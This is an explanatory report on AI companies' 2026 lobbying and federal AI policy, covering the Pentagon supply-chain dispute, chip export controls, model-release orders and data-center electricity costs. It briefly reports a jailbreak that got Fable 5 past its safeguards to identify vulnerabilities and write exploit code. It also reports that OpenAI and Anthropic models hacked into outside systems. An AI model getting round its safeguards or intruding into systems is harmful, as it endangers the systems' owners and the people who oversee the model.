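The California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after the military installed it. The judge found that no such access existed. The government's lawyers had backed away from that claim and argued instead that the department could not trust a company that had criticized it in the press.

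The judge concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process beforehand and misused the supply chain law. She also pointed to inconsistencies in the government's conduct. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before he called Anthropic a danger. The department then kept negotiating and told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close".

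The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on the other statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the limited financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing the supply of vital technology during an active military conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

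The main question is whether that fear was reasonable. The department kept trying to sign a contract, which is evidence against it, since an agency that expected sabotage would be unlikely to do so. Anthropic had also stated its objections openly. The fear is harder to dismiss for future versions of Claude, because Anthropic could train them to refuse uses it believes are wrong, without any back door. How much evidence of such a plan the government needs before it can exclude a supplier depends partly on how far judges should defer to the military.

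TechNet and three other technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the case, as did 149 former judges and a group of OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. Court briefs do not count as lobbying under the LDA, so the spending totals exclude their cost.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime the department can keep Claude out of its own systems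 and out of contractors' defense work. The California court held that the wider measures, against other agencies' use of Claude and contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, were unlawful.

### Anthropic's response in Washington

Days after the designation, Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with strong ties to the Trump administration, Bloomberg reported. Anthropic needed such ties because David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, had accused it of stoking fears to obtain rules that would favor it, which he called a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also complained that it employed liberal staff to lobby for the Biden administration's AI agenda, the Washington Examiner reported.

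Anthropic's form for the first quarter of 2026 listed three in-house lobbyists for the first time. One had worked in the Biden White House. Another had worked in the Defense Department until January 2025, then became deputy chief of staff to a Democratic congressman. The third had been on the staff of the House Financial Services Committee until 2012. Anthropic seems to have used its own staff to reach Democrats and outside firms to reach both parties. Continental Strategy, a firm founded by Republican lobbyists, had worked for Anthropic since May 2025, and Legis1 counted $180,000 in payments to it by that fall. Avenue Solutions, which registered to lobby for Anthropic around the start of 2026, has close relationships with Democrats in Congress.

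Some of this hiring came before the public break with the Pentagon. The lobbying firm Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid registered to represent Anthropic effective December 17, 2025, when the contract talks were still private. Anthropic added three firms at the end of 2025 and three more, including Ballard, in the first half of 2026.

The dispute explains only part of the growth in spending. Anthropic had already spent $840,000 in the last quarter of 2025, so at most $720,000 of the $1.2 million rise over the year can be a response to the events of early 2026. The actual amount is probably lower, because the designation came with less than a month left in the quarter.

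Anthropic listed defense procurement, supply chain risk and the department's acceptable use policy among its lobbying subjects, along with provisions on that policy in the defense authorization and spending bills for fiscal 2027. The form does not give the company's position. Anthropic had just lost a negotiation over contract terms, so Congress was an obvious place to go next. Lawmakers could write limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons into those bills, and such limits would bind the Pentagon regardless of its contracts.

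The form shows that Anthropic lobbied Congress about the Pentagon, but it does not list the Defense Department itself, even though Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, had met Hegseth in person. This is probably because a filer lists the agencies its lobbyists contacted, and neither Amodei nor Heck is one of the seven lobbyists on the form.

By August, Anthropic had created a more senior post for its dealings with governments. According to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026), it named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer while the Pentagon ban and fights over export controls continued. It also faced a June order restricting foreign nationals' access to its newest models.

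### The argument over selling chips to China

Nvidia was Anthropic's main opponent on export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips abroad. The company wanted permission to sell AI chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued throughout 2025 that a ban gives the Chinese market to Huawei and other local chipmakers. In his view, sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and software, and the revenue pays for Nvidia's next designs.

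Anthropic argued that advanced chips are the main thing Chinese AI developers lack, so selling them to China gives away an American advantage in a technology with military uses. In January 2026, Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Who is right depends largely on how fast Chinese companies can make good chips. If they can soon meet China's needs, a ban would cost Nvidia money and barely delay China. If not, each Nvidia chip gives China computing power it would otherwise lack. The Chinese government has been trying to replace American chips whether or not it can buy them, which weakens Huang's argument about dependence.

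Both companies had money at stake. Nvidia would gain a very large market. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers, and with every other buyer of AI chips for a limited supply. The two opponents also had financial ties, since Nvidia had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

### How the ban eased in 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to most of the world. Anthropic supported the rule and asked for tighter limits, while Nvidia attacked it. The Trump administration withdrew it in May.

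In April 2025 the administration had stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. It reversed the decision in July, after Huang met Trump, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. On December 8 Trump said Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. Two days later technology executives and the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman met Trump at the White House and pressed for more exports of AI chips and tools, Bloomberg Government reported.

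Congress did not narrow these permissions. Lawmakers dropped provisions from that year's defense authorization bill that would have limited chipmakers' sales to China. The best known was the GAIN AI Act, which would have made companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed the act. Aquia Group lobbied on it for Anthropic, according to Congress.wiki, a site that summarizes lobbying records.

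Nvidia thus got what it wanted from both the White House and Congress, but its lobbying budget is unlikely to be the reason. Nvidia outspent Anthropic by less than $2 million in 2025, a small sum compared with the billions of dollars in chip sales at issue. Huang's personal access to Trump probably mattered more, and meetings between the two would have added almost nothing to Nvidia's reported lobbying spending.

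### The bills of 2026 and the November rule

Critics in both parties kept trying to restrict the sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block exports of advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026. Anthropic listed it on its first-quarter form. Nvidia and AMD lobbied on changes to the export rules that quarter, according to Axios.

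Anthropic's form links the bill to "model distillation", a method in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation reduces the computing power needed to catch up, so chip controls alone would not stop a country from copying some of the ability that American companies used their chips to create.

Chinese companies can also get around the export controls by renting chips in Southeast Asian data centers and using them over the internet. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring such remote access under export law, but the administration did not act on the problem until November, during a scandal at Nvidia.

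News reports from late October onward described a suspected Chinese intelligence operation against Huang. The reports focused on an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips since June 2024. Huang acknowledged a close personal relationship with the executive. On November 11, lawmakers wrote to the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House, asking them to preserve their records on the matter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

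The Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls, had been investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips into China. Citing news reports, the lawmakers wrote in their letter that the inquiry moved to the Justice Department and then changed after Nvidia representatives communicated with Commerce officials. Those reports do not prove that Nvidia caused the change. If the conversations took place, Nvidia may not have had to disclose them, because the LDA exempts contact with an agency about a law enforcement inquiry that the agency is responsible for.

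Huang resigned in mid-November. His departure and a memo by Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the intelligence about him could strengthen efforts in Congress to restrict chip sales, according to *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The Commerce Department finalized its new export rule on November 16 (Combs, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, 2026). Trump said that bringing Huang back to Nvidia "isn't a bad idea".

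The rule aims to stop companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips in third countries (Wright, *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips*, 2026). It also places new restrictions on overseas data centers to counter smuggling (PBS News, *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips*, 2026). Anthropic had lobbied for tighter controls for almost two years, but the timing suggests that the scandal did more than any lobbying to bring about the rule, or at least hasten it.

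The administration still had reasons to hold back. Wright noted that Trump was due to visit China that week, and officials wanted to cut off Chinese developers without ruining American companies' business abroad. *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (PBS News, 2026) reports that at the end of November, politicians and experts were still debating whether the United States was doing enough to keep its best chips from China.

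## April to June 2026: the record quarter and the rules for releasing new models

From April to June 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, both breaking the records they had set in the first quarter. Their combined $3.17 million was 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and roughly double what they had spent a year earlier. In the same months, the federal government began to intervene in the release of new AI models. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary testing, and ten days later the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to shut down its two newest models.

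### The second-quarter filings

The amounts below come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), which relays figures from CNBC.

| Company | April to June 2026 | Change from January to March |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | down 15% |
| Amazon | $4.36 million | about level |
| Google | $3.57 million | up 25% |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | up 13% |
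| Anthropic | $1.97 million | up 26% |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | little changed |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | up 18% |

The Next Web's headline is true only of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined spending, which was about two and a half times Nvidia's. Anthropic outspent Nvidia on its own, as it had in the first quarter, but OpenAI spent $50,000 less than Nvidia.

The "Magnificent Seven" technology companies (the five older companies in the table, plus Apple and Tesla) together spent $21.25 million, almost the same as in the previous quarter. Meta cut its spending by about $1.1 million, which cancelled out the increases at Google and Microsoft. Quartz attributes the $21.25 million to Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia alone, but those five spent only $17.86 million.

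Issue One found that its wider group of companies spent $41.8 million over the half-year, up 10 percent from the year before. This is consistent with CNBC's flat total, which was compared with the previous quarter. Most of Issue One's increase must have come in the second quarter, since its first-quarter total had barely grown. Issue One also counted 324 lobbyists working for six of the companies, up from 307. Alphabet's count rose from 88 to 111, while the combined count for the other five fell.

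Anthropic's form listed export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defense procurement, AI in health care, and funding for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, according to Axios. OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, and privacy.

### The Financial Times report and its retellings

The most widely repeated account of the quarter was *AI companies spend record sums on Washington lobbying* (Taffe, 2026), published in the Financial Times on July 27. It reported that Anthropic had nearly tripled its half-year spending to $3.53 million and that OpenAI had nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million. The companies' earlier filings support both comparisons, with totals of about $1.28 million and $1.18 million for the first half of 2025. Google and Microsoft each spent as much as in any quarter since 2020, though they may have spent more before then.

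Taffe reported that the lobbyists' main target was the federal rules on releasing new models. They also lobbied on data centers and their power supply, and on whether developers should release their models' parameters as open source. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy said the list of subjects is long because AI is subject to export controls as chips are, needs new infrastructure as telecoms do, is sold to the military, and raises the same liability questions as social media. He said "no single playbook" covers all of that. Among the smaller spenders, Scale AI, a data-labeling company in which Meta owns 49 percent, and Tencent, the Chinese owner of WeChat, increased their budgets.

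Other outlets introduced some errors when they summarized the article. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* reports that OpenAI's half-year spending doubled from the same period in 2022, when OpenAI had no federal lobbyists and therefore no lobbying spending. It also omits a word from the line about Google and Microsoft, which makes their spending sound constant since 2020. It describes the government as halting the launch of Anthropic's Fable model, although Fable had already been on sale for three days.

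Teraz.sk's *Firmy pôsobiace v oblasti AI investujú rekordné sumy do lobingu v USA* (2026), a Slovak summary, is least clear on the parameters issue, which it describes as rules for publishing the parameters of new models. Parameters here means weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The dispute is over whether developers release those numbers, which let anyone who has them run the model on their own computers and change it. Releasing them is a much bigger step than disclosing technical details such as a model's size or how its developer tested it, which is how a reader could easily understand the summary's wording.

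### The executive order of June 2

The White House had been planning some form of model review since at least April. Around the end of that month, officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block them. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

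Officials then argued for weeks about how strict the program should be and whether to make it mandatory. Trump was due to sign a broader version of the order on May 21, but postponed the signing because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft had given the government 90 days to review a model, but the signed version allowed 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Like Huang's meetings with Trump, such calls barely appear in quarterly lobbying filings.

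The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text Trump signed on June 2, is mostly about cybersecurity. It tells several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and it lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". It gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer could:

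- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered one;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early.

The 30-day period in the order comes before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. News stories often described it as a wait before public release. The order also states that nothing in this section of the order authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

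### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. The two share an underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against such uses. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program, could use it.

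At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company would need a license to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. He cited laws that let the government control civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

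US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". The license requirement therefore applied to foreign customers living in the country and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lawyers call this kind of document an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that a particular item now needs a license, without public rulemaking first. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

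The order still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had had access to Fable 5. The timing was bad for the company, which had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier at a valuation of more than $900 billion.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

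The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow finding that did not justify recalling a commercial product. The company argued that such a standard would prevent every frontier lab from releasing new models, since every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some jailbreak. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including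 the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

The administration publicly gave few details of its case. An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official may have been referring to events between June 9 and June 12 that neither side has described.

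Anthropic had a large financial interest in the result of its tests, but it named the models it used, so the Commerce Department and Amazon could have checked the comparison. If the tests are right, the Amazon report gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. There is still a reasonable argument for the government's caution. Fable 5's safeguards restrict access to the abilities of Mythos 5, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 is potentially more serious than the same jailbreak of a weaker model. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of those abilities. These concerns apply to any model of this strength, however, and don't explain why the government had to act that Friday evening.

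### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, and talks continued daily. On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted American partners use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress", according to Semafor's *Exclusive / US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

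Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests, which Fable 5 then passed to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This finding is slightly odd because the old safeguards had led to the order.

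Lutnick's letter listed three commitments from Anthropic, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026): to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic gave more detail in its own post, promising the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help in writing a common industry standard. The executive order had made early access optional, but four weeks later Anthropic promised it as part of a settlement.

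Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers pointed out that the letter does not define a breach. It also gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and offers nothing to the customers who lost a product overnight. The lawyers concluded that directives backed by criminal penalties made the voluntary framework coercive in practice.

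Relations improved after that. Lutnick said on September 2 that the administration now trusted Anthropic and that "they've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). The Defense Department was still defending its supply chain designation in court.

### OpenAI's delay and policy by letter

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was nearly ready when Anthropic shut down Fable 5. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the model with Lutnick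 on June 24.

OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26. It described the arrangement as a request, but wrote in its announcement that such government access should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and companies. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview started.

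An unnamed source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official rejected the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). This accurately describes the June 2 order. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after a rival lost two products in an evening, so it probably did not feel free to refuse. According to Fortune, Altman said that OpenAI had made many changes to the model during the talks, without giving details.

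Both OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the government before releasing their models, so that alone doesn't explain why OpenAI did better. OpenAI had been discussing its release with officials since before Anthropic's shutdown. Anthropic says that the US government and others spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Other companies could learn from the two cases that officials care about hacking ability, but not how much of it is too much or which jailbreaks would lead to an order.

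Gregory Allen, a policy analyst who formerly advised the Center for Strategic and International Studies on AI, made a similar criticism to the Financial Times. He said that even when the government puts its AI policy in writing, it uses letters to single companies rather than rules that apply consistently to all of them. Taffe reports that he called this a real gap in current policy. Lutnick's letters to Anthropic on June 12, 26 and 30 fit this description.

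The one clear advantage of letters is speed. A formal rule usually takes months of public notice and comment, while a new model can reach millions of users in a day. Commerce was also able to withdraw its order after 18 days, when repealing a rule would have taken far longer. But developers who did not receive the letter cannot tell what the standard is, and no court or committee has reviewed it.

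Making policy by letter also changes who has to lobby. A trade association can argue about a general rule for all its members, but a company that may get its own letter needs its own contacts at the Commerce Department and the White House. This gives large labs a reason to keep spending and leaves small ones exposed. Anthropic had the most cause to complain, but in its June 12 statement it still supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress set out a fair and transparent process for using it.

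### The unpublished framework

The framework the executive order required might have answered Allen's criticism. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The next day, officials showed the framework to a group of companies that included Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so the companies it covers have had to work partly from memory. The framework applies to state-of-the-art closed models that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state of the art", according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

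Some companies had seen an earlier draft and sent back edits. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the final version has no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that advanced models cause before their release. In July OpenAI had confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then confirmed three intrusions by its own models. Nobody has said whether the earlier draft contained a reporting rule, so it is not known whether the companies had one removed. Their edits may not count as lobbying contacts, because the LDA exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information.

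Both supporters and opponents of regulation criticized the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and argued that such an important technology should not be regulated through secret, voluntary rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter federal rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, feared a "de facto licensing regime" more burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done. According to Semafor, companies that were not at the briefing might stay out of the program because they know too little about it.

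Fortune reported that Representative Lori Trahan was co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would place oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Under the executive order, the NSA, a military intelligence agency, decides which models count.

The framework for releasing the most capable American models was still unpublished on September 10, according to Watson and Rinaldi's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In November the administration declined to produce the key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders still could not read the rules more than five months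 after Trump signed the order.

### Open-weight models

The framework exempts open-weight models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it states that nothing in it restricts these models once developers release them. However, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

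After release, a government has less control over an open-weight model than over a closed one. Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or rented, so the company could switch it off within hours and add a new classifier two weeks later. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A user who runs an open-weight model at home can leave out any classifier and retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

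The best argument for including open-weight models in testing is that a test can prevent harm only before release. The framework therefore leaves out the models for which early testing would be most useful. It could even give an American developer a reason to publish its weights, if doing so let it avoid review.

Supporters of open weights reply that the benefits are large and that restrictions would mostly hurt Americans. Researchers can study an open-weight model in detail, and a hospital or small company can run one without sending its data to anyone. Chinese developers would keep publishing their models anyway. Hoefer said a framework built on voluntary cooperation was never going to be the right tool for models like Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. If Washington slowed open American models, users might switch to Chinese ones.

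If the best open-weight models are far enough behind the best closed ones, defenders can use the closed models to find and repair software flaws before attackers get the same ability for free. The gap was not large in June. Chinese open-weight models already rivaled Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and Kimi K2.7 could do everything described in the Amazon report. An export control on Fable 5 did not affect these models.

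Taffe reports only that the companies disagree about open-source systems, but what they sell is a rough guide to their interests:

- Anthropic has kept the weights of all its Claude models private. It wants release rules to apply equally to all frontier developers, which could include those that publish weights.
- OpenAI sells access to closed models but released two smaller open-weight ones in 2025, so it has something to lose from strict rules on either kind.
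- Google also does both, with its closed Gemini models and the smaller open-weight Gemma family.
- Meta made its name in AI with the open-weight Llama models.
- Nvidia publishes open-weight models of its own, and it profits whenever other people need chips to run one.

The exemption suits Meta and Nvidia best. The government reviews Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models, while the exemption spares cheaper open competitors that delay.

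### Did the June order drive the spending?

The order of June 12 can explain only a small part of the record spending, although several July news stories linked the two. Axios called the export controls an "inflection point" in Anthropic's dealings with the administration, and the Financial Times emphasized the Fable case.

The order came with 18 days left in the 91-day quarter. Anthropic spent $1.97 million that quarter, $410,000 more than in the first. If its spending would otherwise have stayed level, the order accounted for at most that increase, about a fifth of the total. Even that would have required Anthropic's spending to jump overnight from about $17,000 a day to about $39,000, which is unlikely because lobbying firms usually charge a fixed monthly fee.

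Anthropic's spending was also rising well before June. It grew by $720,000 between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, more than it grew in the second quarter. Google's spending rose 25 percent in the second quarter, almost as much as Anthropic's, though nobody had restricted its models. OpenAI's rose 18 percent, and the White House's request to OpenAI became known only five days before the quarter ended.

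Some of the work the order created would never appear in a filing. Engineers who spent two weeks going through test results with CAISI's researchers were probably not lobbying under the LDA, since it does not cover contact with most career civil servants. Calls to Lutnick count as lobbying, but they cost little.

The longer argument over testing rules is a more likely cause. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it had worked closely with the government for the past ten weeks on the approach behind the executive order, which puts the start in late April. It named the Commerce and Treasury departments among the agencies involved. Its second-quarter form lists both departments among those its lobbyists contacted, though they were not on the first-quarter form.

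Taffe reported that the Treasury Department had never been on Anthropic's list before. He connects the addition with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's threats to sanction Chinese AI labs accused of distilling American models. The executive order may be another reason, because it names the treasury secretary first among the officials who were to design the testing framework and puts him in charge of a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic may well have lobbied the department on both the sanctions and the order.

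## Data centers and electricity: what was asked for in 2026

More than 200 companies, trade associations and advocacy groups reported lobbying the federal government on data centers between April and June 2026, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. The count comes from POLITICO's review of the quarterly filings, reported in *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* (Cama, 2026). Elizabeth Whitney, who lobbies for electric cooperatives and city-owned utilities, told Cama that "almost all my clients are lobbying on this."

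Few of the 200 develop AI models. The list included Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Intel, but also electric utilities, real estate developers, construction unions, and environmental groups such as the Sierra Club. Some suppliers had started lobbying on data centers earlier. *Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress, Trump*, by Larreal, Dayak and Lozada, reports late-2025 filings from Ecolab, which sells cooling services, and Bloom Energy, whose fuel cells make electricity from natural gas.

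The increase is partly due to how little there was to lobby on in the spring of 2025. Energy Secretary Chris Wright did not direct FERC, the regulator of interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, to write rules for data centers until that October. About three dozen companies' filings named the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was introduced on June 18, 2026, only 12 days before the quarter ended.

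Lobbying forms don't show how much the 200 organizations spent on data centers, because each gives one total for all subjects. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) spent $3.5 million on lobbying of all kinds that quarter and Southern Company spent $3.2 million, the most of any energy companies. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, reported less than $5,000, but POLITICO's tally counts it as one organization, the same as PG&E.

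The subject lines in the filings also give little detail about what was asked for. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, spent $2.33 million in the last quarter of 2025 on "data center issues generally" and other matters. Google's filing for the same quarter mentioned data centers only once, in reference to foreign ones, but it also listed the electricity grid.

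The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, focuses entirely on data centers, so its spending comes closest to isolating the money spent lobbying on them. Axios reported that the coalition spent a record $420,000 in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier. Larreal and colleagues put its spending at more than $500,000 in the last quarter of 2025, which would mean $420,000 was not a record. They probably added outside firms' fees to the coalition's own total. Their figure for OpenAI in that quarter, more than $1 million, is also higher than the $890,000 OpenAI reported.

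### How a data center can raise other people's bills

A developer who wants to connect a data center applies to the local utility or to the regional grid operator, which runs the transmission network and power market across one or more states. Engineers study whether the existing lines and power plants could serve the new site when demand is highest. If not, they list the upgrades needed, such as new lines, substations and transformers.

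A data center's developer can pay for grid upgrades directly, or the utility can pay and recover the money from all its customers over many years. New power plants are a second cost. Some utilities own their plants and recover the cost of new ones through their rates. Elsewhere, independent companies sell power in a regional market, where a large new buyer can push up the price for everyone until new plants open.

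Extra demand can also lower bills. Much of a utility's spending is fixed, so a large customer covers part of what households would otherwise pay. PG&E has forecast that each new gigawatt of data center demand could cut rates by 1 to 2 percent under the right conditions, according to NVIDIA's *How FERC's Large-Load Interconnection Actions Help Address Grid Stress, Improve Affordability*.

Suppose a household paid $100 a month for electricity at the start of 2025. Average bills rose by more than 18 percent over the following year and a half, by the figure Castor (2026), the Florida Democrat who co-sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, gave in committee, so the household now pays about $118. Its utility then connects one gigawatt of data centers, or ten sites of 100 megawatts each. PG&E's forecast implies a saving of $1.18 to $2.36 a month. Suppose also that the new lines and plants would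 raise rates by 3 percent, or $3.54 a month, if the utility spread their cost over all customers. (The 3 percent is an invented figure, since the real one varies from project to project.)

| Who pays for the new equipment | Change in the household's monthly bill |
|---|---|
| The data centers | down $1.18 to $2.36 |
| All customers | up $1.18 to $2.36 |
| All customers, after the developers cancel | up $3.54 |

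Regulators worry about data centers that never open, because developers often apply for more connections than they will use. If a utility builds equipment for one of these data centers, its other customers pay for it without a large new customer to share the fixed costs.

A regulated utility generally earns a return on what it builds, so it profits from building for data centers, but state regulators may refuse a rate increase if households are angry. Whitney said utilities want an orderly structure that protects their existing customers and lets them serve the new ones.

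### The voluntary pledge

Under President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, companies promise to pay for all the grid and generation upgrades their data centers need. Hundreds had signed by late July 2026, including utilities and large technology companies. More than 20 organizations reported lobbying on the executive branch's data center policies, which include the pledge and FERC's work.

The pledge publicly commits its signers to the first row of the table, but it is not binding. It also does not specify which upgrades a particular data center "needs". This is often hard to determine because a new line may serve a data center, a growing suburb and a factory at once.

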